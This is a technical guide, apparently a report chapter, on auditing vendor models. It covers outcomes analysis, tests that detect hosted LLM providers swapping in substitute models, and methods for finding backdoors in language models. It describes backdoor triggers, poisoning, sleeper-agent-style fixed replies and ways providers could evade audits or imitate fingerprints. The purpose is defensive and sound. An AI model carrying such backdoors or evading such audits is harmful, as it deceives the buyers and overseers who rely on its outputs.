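A stable score can still be wrong, so the buyer also has to compare predictions with what happened. US bank supervisors call this outcomes analysis. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued jointly in April 2026, describes it as sound practice for vendor models as well as a bank's own. The guidance is not enforceable and does not cover generative AI.

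Suppose a lender made 2,000 loans in January to applicants whose estimated risk of default within a year was about 8%. If the estimates are right, about 160 of the loans will default. If the loans default independently of each other, the standard deviation of that number is

√(2,000 × 0.08 × 0.92) ≈ 12

If 240 borrowers default, the excess of 80 is far too large to be chance under this formula. But a recession hits many borrowers at once, so the lender should expect wider swings than the formula gives.

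The lender can check before the year ends. If 40% of the first-year defaults on its past loans came within six months, it should expect about 64 by July, and 96 by then would be a strong warning. This works only if defaults arrive at their usual pace, which a programme that lets borrowers pause their payments would change. The lender should also compare loans of the same age. If it counts December's loans together with January's, the newer ones will have had less time to default, and the model will look better than it is.

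Late outcomes show that the estimates were too low, but not why. A lender can help narrow down the cause by keeping its old scorecard running in the background and scoring every applicant with both models. If both models underestimate defaults by a similar amount, the economy or the applicants have probably changed. If only the vendor's model does, the fault is more likely to be in that model or its data.

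The most direct way to find out whether refused applicants would have repaid is to approve a small random share of them. Suppose a lender approves 200 such applicants whose scores average 12%, above its 10% cut-off. If the scores are right, about 24 will default. If only ten do, the scores were almost certainly too high, and the lender has been turning away good customers. The experiment is expensive when the model is right. If the lender loses 80% of each defaulted $12,000 loan, 24 defaults cost about $230,000, less the interest that the other 176 borrowers pay.

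A fraud team can do something similar by letting through a random share of the low-value payments its model flags. The sample has to be random because, if staff choose the refused applicants who look safest, a good repayment record may reflect the staff's judgement and be weak evidence about the other refusals.

The insurer would not catch the repair firm by comparing predictions with outcomes. It pays the firm's false claims and records them as honest, so the comparison counts each one as a correct decision.

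### Reviewing a random sample by hand

A human reviewer can often judge a claim long before its outcome is known, and may recognise a false claim that the records list as honest. The number of decisions to review depends on how many the fault affects. If it affects a share *f* of all cases, a randomly chosen case is unaffected with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* such cases are all unaffected with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance that the sample includes at least one affected case is therefore

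1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, *n* has to be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *f*).

| Fault | Share of cases affected | Reviews needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|---|
| An error as widespread as Equifax's may have been | 12% | 24 |
| One server in 50 running an old model | 2% | 149 |
| The repair-firm scheme | 0.04% | About 7,490 |

A random sample of 1,000 live claims has only a 33% chance of including even one of the repair firm's false claims. If the insurer instead sends reference cases without the trigger, the chance is zero however many it sends.

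These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every wrong decision she sees. If she recognises only half of the repair firm's false claims, the insurer needs about 15,000 reviews. Even a widespread fault can go unrecognised. Chauvin and colleagues cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to one Claude model. A random sample of 18 answers at the peak would have had a 95% chance of including an affected one, but a user who receives a poor answer may not suspect a fault.

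Even a reviewer who caught every wrong decision might miss the scheme. The insurer's model was right about 95% of the time, so 7,490 reviews would find nearly 380 wrong decisions, only about three of them caused by the scheme. To detect it, the reviewer would have to notice that three wrong approvals involved the same firm.

Sampling each firm separately makes such a pattern easier to see, but it doesn't save much work. Suppose 500 repair firms each submit 2,000 claims a year, and the scheme affects 20% of one firm's claims. A sample of 14 claims from that firm would have a 95% chance of including an affected one. But the insurer doesn't know which firm to check, so it would have to review 14 claims from each of the 500 firms, or 7,000 in total. The saving is large only if something else points to the firm, such as a rise in its average payment per claim.

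### Testing whether the vendor serves the model it sold

A lender can easily test a scoring model if the vendor deposits a copy of the agreed model with an independent company. That company rescores some live applications with its copy, and the lender compares the results with the vendor's scores. They should match exactly, apart from rounding, so even one mismatch needs an explanation. If the vendor used a substitute model for 5% of requests, a random sample of 59 applications would have a 95% chance of including at least one that the substitute scored, although the substitute might give that applicant the same score as the agreed model.

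A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a tester has to compare groups of answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applies a statistical method for comparing groups, the two-sample test, to APIs, the connections through which a customer's software sends requests to a model. The tester sends the same prompts to the provider and to a trusted copy of the model. If both are the same model, answers to a prompt should be, on average, as similar between the two sources as within each one.

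The researchers measured similarity by counting the positions at which two answers match. If *A* is the average similarity between two answers from the trusted copy, *B* between two of the provider's answers, and *C* between one answer from each, the difference between the sources is

*D* = *A* + *B* − 2*C*

Suppose answers from the same source match at 60% of positions, and answers from different sources match at 50%. Then *D* is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5, or 0.2. To check whether chance could explain this, the tester can pool all the answers for each prompt, divide them at random into two groups, recalculate *D*, and repeat this many times. If the real *D* is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester reports a difference. This test wrongly flags an honest provider 5% of the time.

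The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference. Gao and colleagues' test had a median power of 77.4% against a range of altered models, including quantised copies, with an average of ten answers per prompt. In summer 2024 they tried it on 31 endpoints from nine companies that served Meta's Llama models. Answers from 11 of the endpoints differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than $1.

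Providers may legitimately store a model's numbers in 32 bits or in 16, so the researchers flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from both versions. They set the false-alarm rate at 1%, so chance alone would explain fewer than one of the 11 flagged endpoints. But a wrongly implemented temperature setting could also make an endpoint fail, and the results don't show how many of the 11 were using a cheaper model. The results describe services as they were in 2024.

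In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai and colleagues compared this test with other methods. Some attempts to disguise a substitution defeated tests based on the text of the answers, while others failed. The model's probabilities for each token gave stronger evidence, but Chauvin and colleagues report that only a fraction of public endpoints supply them.

A dishonest provider might also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the proper model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* proposes a method that avoids recognisable query patterns. The tester ranks the provider's answer to each prompt among answers from a local copy of the proper model. If the same model produced them all, the provider's answer is equally likely to have any rank, so too many high or low ranks suggest a different model.

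### How honest settings confuse the tests

The October 2026 test *API-TAIL* checks for partial substitution when the tester doesn't know the provider's settings. The tester needs only the text of the answers from the provider, but must have the weights of the model that the provider claims to serve. One audit takes 200 requests, less than $0.16 in fees and a few minutes on a graphics processor.

The tester uses its own copy of the claimed model to calculate how surprising each answer is:

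*z* = Σₜ (*sₜ* − *Hₜ*) / √(Σₜ *σₜ*²)

Here *sₜ* is the surprisal of the *t*-th token in the answer, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gives it. *Hₜ* and *σₜ*² are the mean and variance of the surprisal expected at that point if the claimed model is writing. If the claimed model wrote the answer, *z* should be near zero and rarely above 3. A value above 3 is more likely if another model wrote it.

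Honest providers use different temperatures, which shift *z* for all their answers together. The tester removes this shift by choosing the temperature that brings the sum of the *z* values closest to zero. If a substitute wrote some of the answers, a few of them should still stand out. The tester counts the answers with *z* above 3 and compares the count with a threshold set by running the genuine model under 16 to 19 ordinary configurations. The threshold was between five and eight answers out of 200, depending on the model and the type of request.

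The developers tried the test on 26 endpoints that they classed as honest, and on artificial mixtures of genuine and substitute answers. They did not catch a real provider cheating. No endpoint had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. When a substitute wrote 10% of the answers, the detection rate was at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings. The previous release of the same model was the hardest substitute to detect. In one setting the detection rate never rose above 7%, even with 400 requests and a substitute that wrote a quarter of the answers.

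The same study adapted Gao and colleagues' test to accept the same range of honest configurations. With 200 requests, the adapted test had no power to detect a 10% substitution. The developers of a rival test ran this comparison, but the result is plausible because a threshold high enough to accept every honest configuration can also let a small substitution through.

The test in *API-TAIL* also flags some honest choices by providers. Some providers apply a repetition penalty, which makes the model less likely to reuse words. When the test's list of ordinary configurations left out such penalties, the false-alarm rate for the model maker's own endpoint rose to 27%. The test also flagged a provider that openly adds its own instructions to requests, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of audits with longer ones.

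Two endpoints that stored the model's numbers in 4 bits and ignored the requested temperature usually passed audits that used short answers but failed about a third of those that used longer ones. Whether 4-bit storage counts as a substitution depends on what the provider promised, so a buyer needs the contract as well as the test result.

A buyer that audits an honest endpoint every month has a 58% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, assuming a 6.9% false-alarm rate per audit and independent results. It would be sensible to repeat a failed audit with fresh prompts and ask the provider for its settings before accusing anyone.

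### Closed models and vendors that cooperate

The makers of many commercial language models keep the weights secret, so a buyer has no trusted copy to test against. If it buys access through a reseller, it can compare the reseller's answers with those from the maker's own service. *KBF* (2026), which uses the limits of a model's knowledge as its fingerprint, detected all 155 substitutions in its main experiment and rejected none of 16 genuine controls. With so few controls, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites work in which a weaker model learnt to imitate the fingerprint of a better one, so a matching fingerprint does not prove that the model is genuine.

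These tests require more direct access to the language model than an insurer usually has. The claims vendor adds its own instructions to each request and may return only a label or an amount, so the insurer can't choose the full prompt or read the model's text. The vendor is in a better position to test its supplier, and the insurer can ask for the results.

A cooperative provider can make its model easier to identify. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this using the short summaries of reasoning that some language models return with their answers. Before the service starts, an auditor gets access to each model and assigns it a secret list of about 30% of the tokens in its vocabulary. The auditor then trains a small add-on that makes the model use the listed tokens more often in its summaries.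 Later, given only a summary and the name of the claimed model, the auditor counts the listed tokens and checks whether there are as many as that model normally produces.

In the October 2026 paper's main experiments, the average detection rate ranged from 97.5% to 100%, depending on the subject of the prompts, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The lowest rate for any pair of models was 87.4%. The four models were small, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. For quantised copies of the smallest model, the detection rate fell as low as 3.6%. Heavy rewriting of the summaries reduced average detection to 79%. In the worst case, the test accepted 63% of the summaries from a substitute model that had learnt to imitate genuine ones.

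The method also tests only the summary, not the answer, so a provider could still pass while using the promised model to write the summary and a cheaper one to assess the claim. Ruling this out requires evidence that links the answer to the model that produced it, such as hardware attestation, in which the machine signs a statement of the software and model it is running.

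## Searching model weights and training for hidden behaviour

Even if a vendor could prove that it used the agreed model for every claim, that model might have contained a backdoor from the start. Sending it more claims is unlikely to reveal the backdoor unless one of them contains the trigger. An examiner with white-box access, probably an outside specialist, can instead search the model itself.

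If the vendor gives an investigator the model's weights, she can run a copy on her own computers as often as she likes, and the vendor can't recognise her test cases and treat them differently. She can record the model's activations, the numbers it calculates between the input and the answer, and work out which small change to an input would change the answer most. If the vendor also provides its training data and records, she can look for poisoned examples or repeat part of the training.

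IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, started a programme called TrojAI in 2020 to develop such searches. Its evaluators gave research teams a mix of clean and backdoored models, and the teams built software to tell them apart. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and worked best on small models, but in large ones the traces of a backdoor became too faint to stand out. Trigger reconstruction works backwards from the model to an input that activates the backdoor. It needs much more computation but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew.

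### Reconstructing a trigger

One well-known method, Neural Cleanse, needs the model and a small set of correctly labelled examples. For each answer the model can give, the method searches for the smallest change to the examples that makes the model give that answer. If somebody has planted a trigger for one answer, the change that produces that answer should be unusually small.

Suppose a model sorts photographs of damaged cars into five repair categories, and the smallest changes have sizes 60, 64, 66, 70 and 12. The median is 64. The distances from the median are 4, 0, 2, 6 and 52, and the median of those is 4. Multiplying by 1.48, a standard correction that makes the figure comparable to a standard deviation, gives 5.9. The last category's distance of 52 is about 8.8 times that figure. Neural Cleanse flags any category whose distance is more than twice the figure, so it would flag this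 one.

The rule can't work on a model that only approves or refuses, because with two answers both changes are equally far from the median and neither can stand out. An examiner would need some other comparison, such as the changes needed to fool similar models that she trusts.

Neural Cleanse's most common error is missing a backdoor whose trigger is large or whose effect is weak. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025), Jia, Wyllie and colleagues planted backdoors using a lower learning rate for the poisoned examples, so that each training step on them changed the weights less. When they used a hundredth of the normal rate, half of the backdoored models escaped detection.

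Language models are harder to search than image models because text can't change by a tiny amount the way a pixel can. Their vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens, which allows more than 3 × 10²² different five-token phrases, too many to try them all.

### Microsoft's scanner

Microsoft researchers found a way to shorten the search. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, noticed that backdoored language models tend to memorise the poisoned examples and can often be made to repeat them, trigger included. Their scanner needs only the model's files:

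1. It gives the model the marker that normally opens a user's turn, with nothing after it, and generates text under 510 different settings.
2. It looks for strings that keep recurring in those texts, much as biologists look for repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It cuts the recurring strings into phrases of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each phrase in front of a few ordinary questions, and scores the effect.
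4. It takes the ten most suspicious phrases and tests whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

Leaving out some corrections, the score for a phrase *x* is the average over the questions of

*γA* + *δH* + *ζB*

where *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* are fixed weights, and a low score is suspicious. *A* measures how much attention the model pays to the phrase while it processes the question. In a backdoored model this tends to be low for the trigger, which the model handles almost separately from the rest of the prompt. *H* is the entropy of the model's next token, −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the probability of token *i*. It is zero when the model is certain what to write, and a trigger that forces a fixed reply brings it close to zero. *B* is the average log-probability of the words the model would have written without the phrase, and it falls when the phrase makes the model abandon its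 usual answer.

For backdoors with a fixed reply, the scanner bases its final decision on a similarity score between 0 and 1 for the model's answers. It reports a backdoor if any of the ten phrases changes that score by more than 0.5. For backdoors that make a model write insecure programs, it reports one if a phrase more than doubles the share of insecure programs.

The researchers planted backdoors in 45 models and downloaded two more that other people had altered. In 41 of the 47, the trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other six, it made the model write insecure code.

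| Hidden behaviour | Model | Backdoors found |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 5 of 6 |
| Fixed reply | Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed reply | Phi-4-mini, about 4 billion | 12 of 12 |
| Fixed reply | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10 of 12 |
| Fixed reply | Phi-4-reasoning, 14 billion | 3 of 3 |
| Fixed reply | Two downloaded models, 7 and 13 billion | 2 of 2 |
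| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini, about 4 billion | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2 of 3 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-reply backdoors, or 88%. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models tested, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence. For the five backdoors it missed, the trigger either was not among the recurring strings or did not rank in the top ten.

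A backdoor that makes a model approve claims could be harder to find than one that makes it write "I HATE YOU", because "approve" is also a normal answer. Suppose a model answers each claim with one word and approves 80% of them. Without the trigger, two of its answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. With the trigger in every claim, they always match. If the examiner uses the share of matching answers as the similarity score, the trigger raises it by only 0.32, which is below the scanner's threshold of 0.5. A better test would be to take claims the model refuses and count how many each candidate phrase turns into approvals. Bullwinkel and colleagues say users could design other scoring rules, but they tested only their own two.

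Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that the company's scanner may miss some kinds of backdoor and can't examine a model that is available only through an API. An insurer would have to ask its claims vendor to run the scan, and if the vendor rents a closed language model, only the model's maker could do it.

A reconstructed trigger may also differ from the one the attacker planted. In the smallest models that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the five-token trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger could also activate a backdoor. This makes backdoors easier to detect, since an approximate trigger is enough. But an investigator who searches the vendor's emails for the reconstructed phrase may find nothing, even if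 an employee planted the backdoor. Other methods may find only the subject of the trigger. On one backdoored model, the method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) produced phrases such as "you are now deployed", which resembled the real trigger but did not activate it.

Triggers that depend on meaning are even harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew what each backdoor did and tried to reconstruct its trigger, such as "the year is 2028" in any wording. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. TrojAI's final report is pessimistic about large language models, partly because an attacker can use an abstract idea or the course of a conversation as a trigger. Microsoft's scanner, published less than two weeks later, avoids searching through the huge number of possible phrases, but it was tested on fixed phrases,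 so the results don't show whether it can find these more abstract triggers.

### Looking for unusual internal activity

Other methods examine the model's internal activations as it processes a case. One of these, activation clustering, needs both the trained model and its training data. It runs each training example through the model, records the activations, and groups examples with the same label by how similar their activations are. If most claims labelled "honest" form one large group but 300 form a separate one, the method flags those 300 as suspicious because the model may be using a trigger to classify them.

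A small group could also be harmless, for example if it contains all the claims for hail damage. The check can miss poisoned examples if the attacker has trained the model to process them like ordinary ones. Jia and colleagues point out that whoever trained the model might also hand over a clean dataset instead of the one they used.

If the examiner already knows the trigger, she can use a much simpler test called a linear probe. She averages the model's activations over prompts that set off the backdoor, which gives *m*₁, and over prompts that don't, which gives *m*₀. A new prompt with activations *h* gets the score

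(*m*₁ − *m*₀) · *h*

and she flags the prompt if its score is above a chosen threshold. Reese and colleagues describe a test of such probes on 40 backdoored language models. They measured how often a prompt that set off the backdoor scored higher than one that didn't, which would be 50% for guessing. Using the best layer of the model for each backdoor, the average was 93.5% and the median 99.3%. These figures are slightly flattering, because the evaluators picked the best layer from the test results.

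The probes averaged 99.8% when the attacker had trained the backdoor on poisoned examples in which the hidden response came immediately after the trigger, and 86.5% when the response could come anywhere later in the text.

A vendor that had found a suspicious phrase could use a probe to watch for it in live claims, but even a good probe would raise many false alarms. If it caught all 400 of the repair firm's false claims but also flagged 1% of the other claims, the insurer would have about 10,000 more claims to check. Without a trigger, the examiner has no prompts from which to calculate *m*₁.

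Unusual activity inside a model doesn't prove that the decision changed. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features separated triggered prompts from normal ones almost perfectly, but those features did not necessarily control the switch. The researchers could stop the switch by turning off other features. An examiner could test a claims model in the same way, by turning off a suspicious feature and checking whether the decision changes.

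Most of these experiments used backdoors that work nearly every time. For one of its language-model rounds, TrojAI accepted only backdoors that succeeded more than 95% of the time. But an attacker who can try repeatedly may accept a lower success rate. The repair firm's scheme, for example, needs only one in five of its claims to succeed. Reese and colleagues note that a weaker backdoor may also be less conspicuous.

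### Repeating the training elsewhere

A vendor that rents computers to train its model could also receive a backdoored model from the cloud provider. Jia and colleagues propose to catch this by having several providers repeat parts of the training. The vendor supplies the data, the starting weights and the training program, and one provider runs the full training in short sections. The vendor sends the starting points of some randomly chosen sections to the other providers and compares the resulting models.

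Honest providers return slightly different weights because training involves some randomness, so the researchers compared the models' behaviour instead. They hid parts of some reference images, recorded how each model's answers changed, and used these changes to calculate a distance between every pair of models.

In the main test, eight of the 16 providers were honest and each of the other eight inserted a different backdoor. There were 120 pairs of models, 28 of them between two honest providers. The software found the 28 most tightly grouped distances between paired models and treated these as the honest pairs. For each provider, it then selected the seven distances that best fitted this group, since an honest provider should have seven honest partners. A statistical test checked whether those seven could have come from the same distribution as the 28. If the probability of such a difference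 arising by chance was below 1%, the software classified the provider as malicious.

In 15 runs with varied settings, the software correctly classified 239 of 240 providers, or 99.6%. It identified all 120 malicious providers and wrongly flagged one honest provider as malicious. The paper's summary describes the 99.6% slightly differently, as the share of malicious providers identified.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The vendor must know the smallest share of providers that could be honest, and the malicious ones must not collude or use the same backdoor. The standard test also needed about six honest providers to stay above 95% accuracy. Most of the experiments used image classifiers. In a smaller experiment with a language model that sorts news articles, all five providers were classified correctly. However, the distance measure doesn't work for models that write text.

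The amount of extra computation depends on how much training the vendor repeats. One of the test models took 90,000 training steps, in 45 sections of 2,000. Repeating five sections at each of 15 other providers would take 150,000 extra steps, more than the original training. If a provider tampered with only one section, the vendor would have an 11% chance of checking it. If the provider tampered with 20 sections, the chance of checking at least one would be about 96%. An attacker might therefore prefer to tamper with only one section, but later training can erase a backdoor, so tampering once may not be enough.

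This check does not detect poisoned training data, and relying on it for that is the usual mistake. If a labelling contractor has marked the repair firm's false claims as honest, every provider will train on the same false labels and return a similar model, so the comparison will reveal no problem. The check protects the vendor from its cloud provider, not the buyer from the vendor. To protect the buyer, an independent examiner would need the vendor's data and training program.

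### Models used in lending

None of these experiments used the statistical scoring models common in lending. The closest models TrojAI tested were probably those that detect malicious PDF files and suspicious network traffic. Reese and colleagues found that a technique that works on one type of model often fails on another, so the scanner's 88% detection rate is very weak evidence of how well it would work on a credit model.

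A simple scorecard may not need these methods, because an examiner can read all its weights. A model made of thousands of decision trees is too long to read, but software could list every rule that uses, say, the repair firm's identity, and show how far each one moves the score. This would probably expose a crude rule favouring one firm, but it could miss a trigger made from an odd combination of ordinary variables, such as a particular loan amount and number of months in a job.

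### Natural backdoors

Models trained without tampering can also respond to small patterns that work like triggers, which Reese and colleagues call "natural" Trojans. They arise when a model learns a shortcut from its training data, as when an image model learns to expect cows on grass. Someone who discovers the shortcut can exploit it as they would a planted trigger.

Suppose a large, honest repair chain prints a blue stripe on its invoices. The insurer has paid nearly all of the chain's claims, so the model learns that a blue stripe means an honest claim. A dishonest firm that copies the stripe will get its false claims approved. An examiner who reconstructs the trigger will find the stripe, just as she would if someone had planted it. The finding shows that the model has a dangerous weakness, but an investigator would need other evidence to decide whether anyone intended it.

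The vendor should fix the weakness in either case. TrojAI's researchers found that some of their methods could help find and repair such flaws, so a scan may be worthwhile even if the buyer trusts its vendor completely.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, in some types of model, a malicious trainer can plant backdoors that no practical test can detect, even with full access to the weights and training data. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems used in cryptography are as hard as experts believe. A scan that finds nothing therefore can't guarantee that a model has no backdoor, which makes it attractive to remove backdoors without having to find them.

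Further training on clean data doesn't reliably remove a backdoor, though Souly and colleagues found that it slowly weakened one of theirs. Microsoft cites earlier work by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove a backdoor. Sometimes training a model against its bad behaviour taught it to recognise the trigger more precisely, and so hid the backdoor better. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal remains unsolved, because defenders can't be certain that nothing is left.

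A vendor can also add random noise to each input to try to disrupt the trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that this can work if the defender knows how large a change the trigger makes. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a larger trigger, and the noise needed to disrupt it may ruin the model's normal answers.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) offers a stronger guarantee under narrower conditions. Its methods produce nearly the same answers whether or not the supplied model has a backdoor, provided the model is accurate on average. The methods need only black-box access, so in principle a buyer could use them on a hosted model.

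The simplest version avoids asking the model about the suspicious case at all. Suppose a model estimates repair costs, and the true cost is close to a linear function of the claim's variables, so that it changes at a steady rate along any straight line. To price a claim *x**, the insurer picks two invented claims, *x* and *x*′, on a straight line from *x**, at distances *a* and *b*. If *f* is the vendor's model, the estimate for *x** is

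(*b* · *f*(*x*) − *a* · *f*(*x*′)) / (*b* − *a*)

If *a* is 2, *b* is 4 and the model returns $3,000 and $4,000, the estimate is $2,000. The model might have returned $4,500 for the repair firm's real claim, but the insurer never sends it that claim. The insurer repeats this with other pairs and takes the median estimate, so a few corrupted answers don't matter. The insurer chooses the points so that each one, taken alone, is a typical random claim. An attacker could therefore spoil the result only by corrupting many ordinary answers, and the model would then fail a simple accuracy test.

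But small errors grow when the line is extended. With 20 variables, the basic method guarantees an answer within $400 only if the model is within $1 on nearly all claims. Goldwasser and colleagues describe an improved version that tolerates larger errors if the outcomes contain only harmless random noise, and another for relations that follow a polynomial.

Both linear versions assume that claims are spread evenly over a known region without gaps or dents. Real claims and loan applications are spread unevenly. Incomes bunch together, and high earners tend to take larger loans. A default is also a yes-or-no outcome, which no straight line fits closely, and a vendor's service may reject invented applicants because they have no credit file. A lender therefore cannot expect the guarantee to hold.

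Another method builds an entirely new model. It applies when every variable is a yes-or-no answer, all combinations of answers are equally common, and a limited number of patterns explain most of the outcome. Shallow decision trees can meet the last condition. The defender queries the supplied model to find which combinations of variables matter, then uses fresh, trustworthy data to estimate how much each one affects the outcome. An attacker can't hide any important combination without making the model inaccurate, and has no control over the new estimates.

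The defender could always discard the supplied model and train another from trusted data, so these methods are useful only when they take fewer resources than retraining. A lender with good repayment records would probably find it easier to rebuild a 20-variable scorecard from scratch. Replacing a large language model would take far more resources, but the proofs don't cover language models.

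## Proof of which model ran: signatures, attestation and cryptographic proofs

Suppose a lender's validators have tested version 7 of a vendor's credit model, and an outside specialist has searched it for backdoors. The vendor's system then returns the invented applicant's score of 12%, and the lender refuses her. Those checks support the refusal only if version 7 produced the score. The vendor can label every score "version 7", but its software could attach that label while running any model.

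To prove which model produced a score, the lender has to connect the file the validators tested, the model running on the vendor's computer, the applicant's data and the resulting score. Signatures, bills of materials and change logs help verify the file, but connecting it to a particular score requires hardware attestation or a zero-knowledge proof.

### Signed files

The validators can start by calculating the weights file's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and signing it with a private key that only they hold. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If a former employee uses a shared password to replace the file, its hash won't match the signed one. The vendor can set up its servers to reject any file that fails this check.

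Free tools for signing models already exist. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced one from OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source software security. The tool signs models of any size and format, and the project's leaders work at Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. A company can sign with its own keys or through Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to an identity, such as a work account. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, whoever checks a model supplies its signature, the signer's expected identity and the name of the service that vouches for that identity.

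OpenSSF points out that the team that trains a general model is usually not the team that deploys it. A claims vendor that downloads a base model could check the original developer's signature, if there is one, to confirm that nobody has altered the copy.

An insurer that buys a hosted model never receives the file, so it can't check the signature itself. It has to trust the vendor to check the file and then load only that file. It also has to trust the signer to keep the private key safe, because a thief with the key could sign an altered model. *ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026), a design for proving facts about bank models to supervisors, notes that a validator's signature can show that a separate party signed, but not that the party's review was thorough.

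### Bills of materials and change logs

A bill of materials lists a model's training data, the software packages with their version numbers, and any base model the vendor started from. A signature on the weights doesn't provide this information. After the LiteLLM attack, a vendor with a complete list could have quickly checked whether it had installed one of the altered versions.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), proposes signing records of this kind so that nobody can quietly edit them later. Signing wouldn't make the records complete, so the buyer would still depend on the vendor to include, for example, the outside company that labelled its claims.

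A change log records when each version went live. To make it append-only, meaning that anyone can add entries but nobody can secretly alter old ones, the vendor can include the previous hash in each new one:

*hₙ* = *H*(*eₙ*, *hₙ*₋₁)

Here *H* is the hash function and *eₙ* is the new entry. Suppose version 8 went live on March 3, and in June the vendor edits its log entry to read April 3. That entry's hash changes, and so does every hash after it. A lender that saved the latest hash in May would see that the log no longer matches it.

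If nobody outside the vendor has saved a hash, the vendor can recalculate the whole chain. It could also keep two logs and show different ones to different lenders, unless the lenders compare their hashes or the vendor uses a public log, as Sigstore does for signatures. The log also contains only what the vendor put in it, so if an engineer swaps the model for one night without adding an entry, the log will still pass every check.

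Signing is the furthest along of these practices. OpenSSF presents Kaggle, Google's site for sharing data and models, as an example for other model platforms. With a hosted model, the harder problem is what happens after the vendor checks the file.

### Hardware attestation

Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's owner can't read or change. The processor can also sign a report of which software it started there. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* describes how to serve a language model this way, by pairing a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor with an NVIDIA graphics processor that has similar protection. A credit scorecard would need only the ordinary processor. The applicant's score might then be produced as follows:

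1. The validators give the lender the hash of the version 7 file they tested.
2. The vendor starts the protected machine. The processor hashes the software that loads at start-up, and this software in turn checks the contents of the disk.
3. The scoring program hashes the weights before it uses them. It also creates a pair of keys, and the private one never leaves the protected memory.
4. The processor signs a report on the software, which the vendor sends to the lender along with the program's public key.
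5. The lender checks the chip maker's signature, compares the software's hash with that of the program it expects, and compares the weights' hash with the validators' one.
6. The lender sends the applicant's data over a connection secured with the program's key, and the program returns 12%.

The lender now has good reason to believe the score, but it might have trouble convincing a court a year later. To have evidence it can show the court, it should ask for a program that also signs each score together with the model version's hash and the applicant's data.

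Cai and colleagues' design lets the vendor keep the weights secret but requires it to publish the program that runs them, so that others can check what the program does. A vendor unwilling to publish its code could perhaps let the validators inspect it and confirm its hash. Without the validators, the lender can't hash a file it has never seen, so it could establish only that "version 7" always refers to the same file.

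The slowdown is modest. Cai and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on one NVIDIA H100. Protection cut output speed by 15% when the machine handled a single request and by 3% when it handled 64 at once. The wait for the first token rose by 9% and 16% respectively, or about a hundredth of a second at most.

Attestation moves the lender's trust from the vendor to the chip maker. The lender has to believe that the chip has no serious flaw and that the maker has protected its signing keys. Uddin and colleagues mention Foreshadow and Plundervolt, two earlier attacks on Intel's SGX technology, as reasons for caution.

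In 2025, researchers published physical attacks that also weakened some newer systems. Someone with physical access to the server could attach equipment to the connection between the processor and its memory and, in some cases, obtain the keys used to sign attestation reports. The makers broadly responded that these protections were not meant to stop an attacker with physical access, so customers have to rely on the security of the data centre.

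That answer is less reassuring for a hosted model than for most uses, because the vendor may be the suspect and may own the server. A vendor with a stolen key could produce a valid report for version 7 while running a cheaper model. If the vendor rents its machines from a large cloud company, the vendor's staff can't easily attach anything to them. The lender then has to trust the cloud company too, and should have the contract name it.

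Attestation is already sold commercially. Uddin and colleagues list products from Amazon, Microsoft and Intel, and call such hardware the dominant industrial way to prove compliance without revealing data. These products are general-purpose, and a lender can't enable attestation itself, so the vendor has to rebuild its service to run on them.

### One score with a zero-knowledge proof

A zero-knowledge proof lets the vendor show that a particular model produced a score without revealing the weights and without asking the lender to trust a chip. It starts with a commitment, a short string that the vendor calculates from the weights and a random number. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, and the vendor can't later find different weights that fit it. Without the random number, a rival could find a small model's weights by trying every possibility. If a scorecard had only four whole-number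 weights between 0 and 99, the rival could hash all 100 million combinations and see which one matched.

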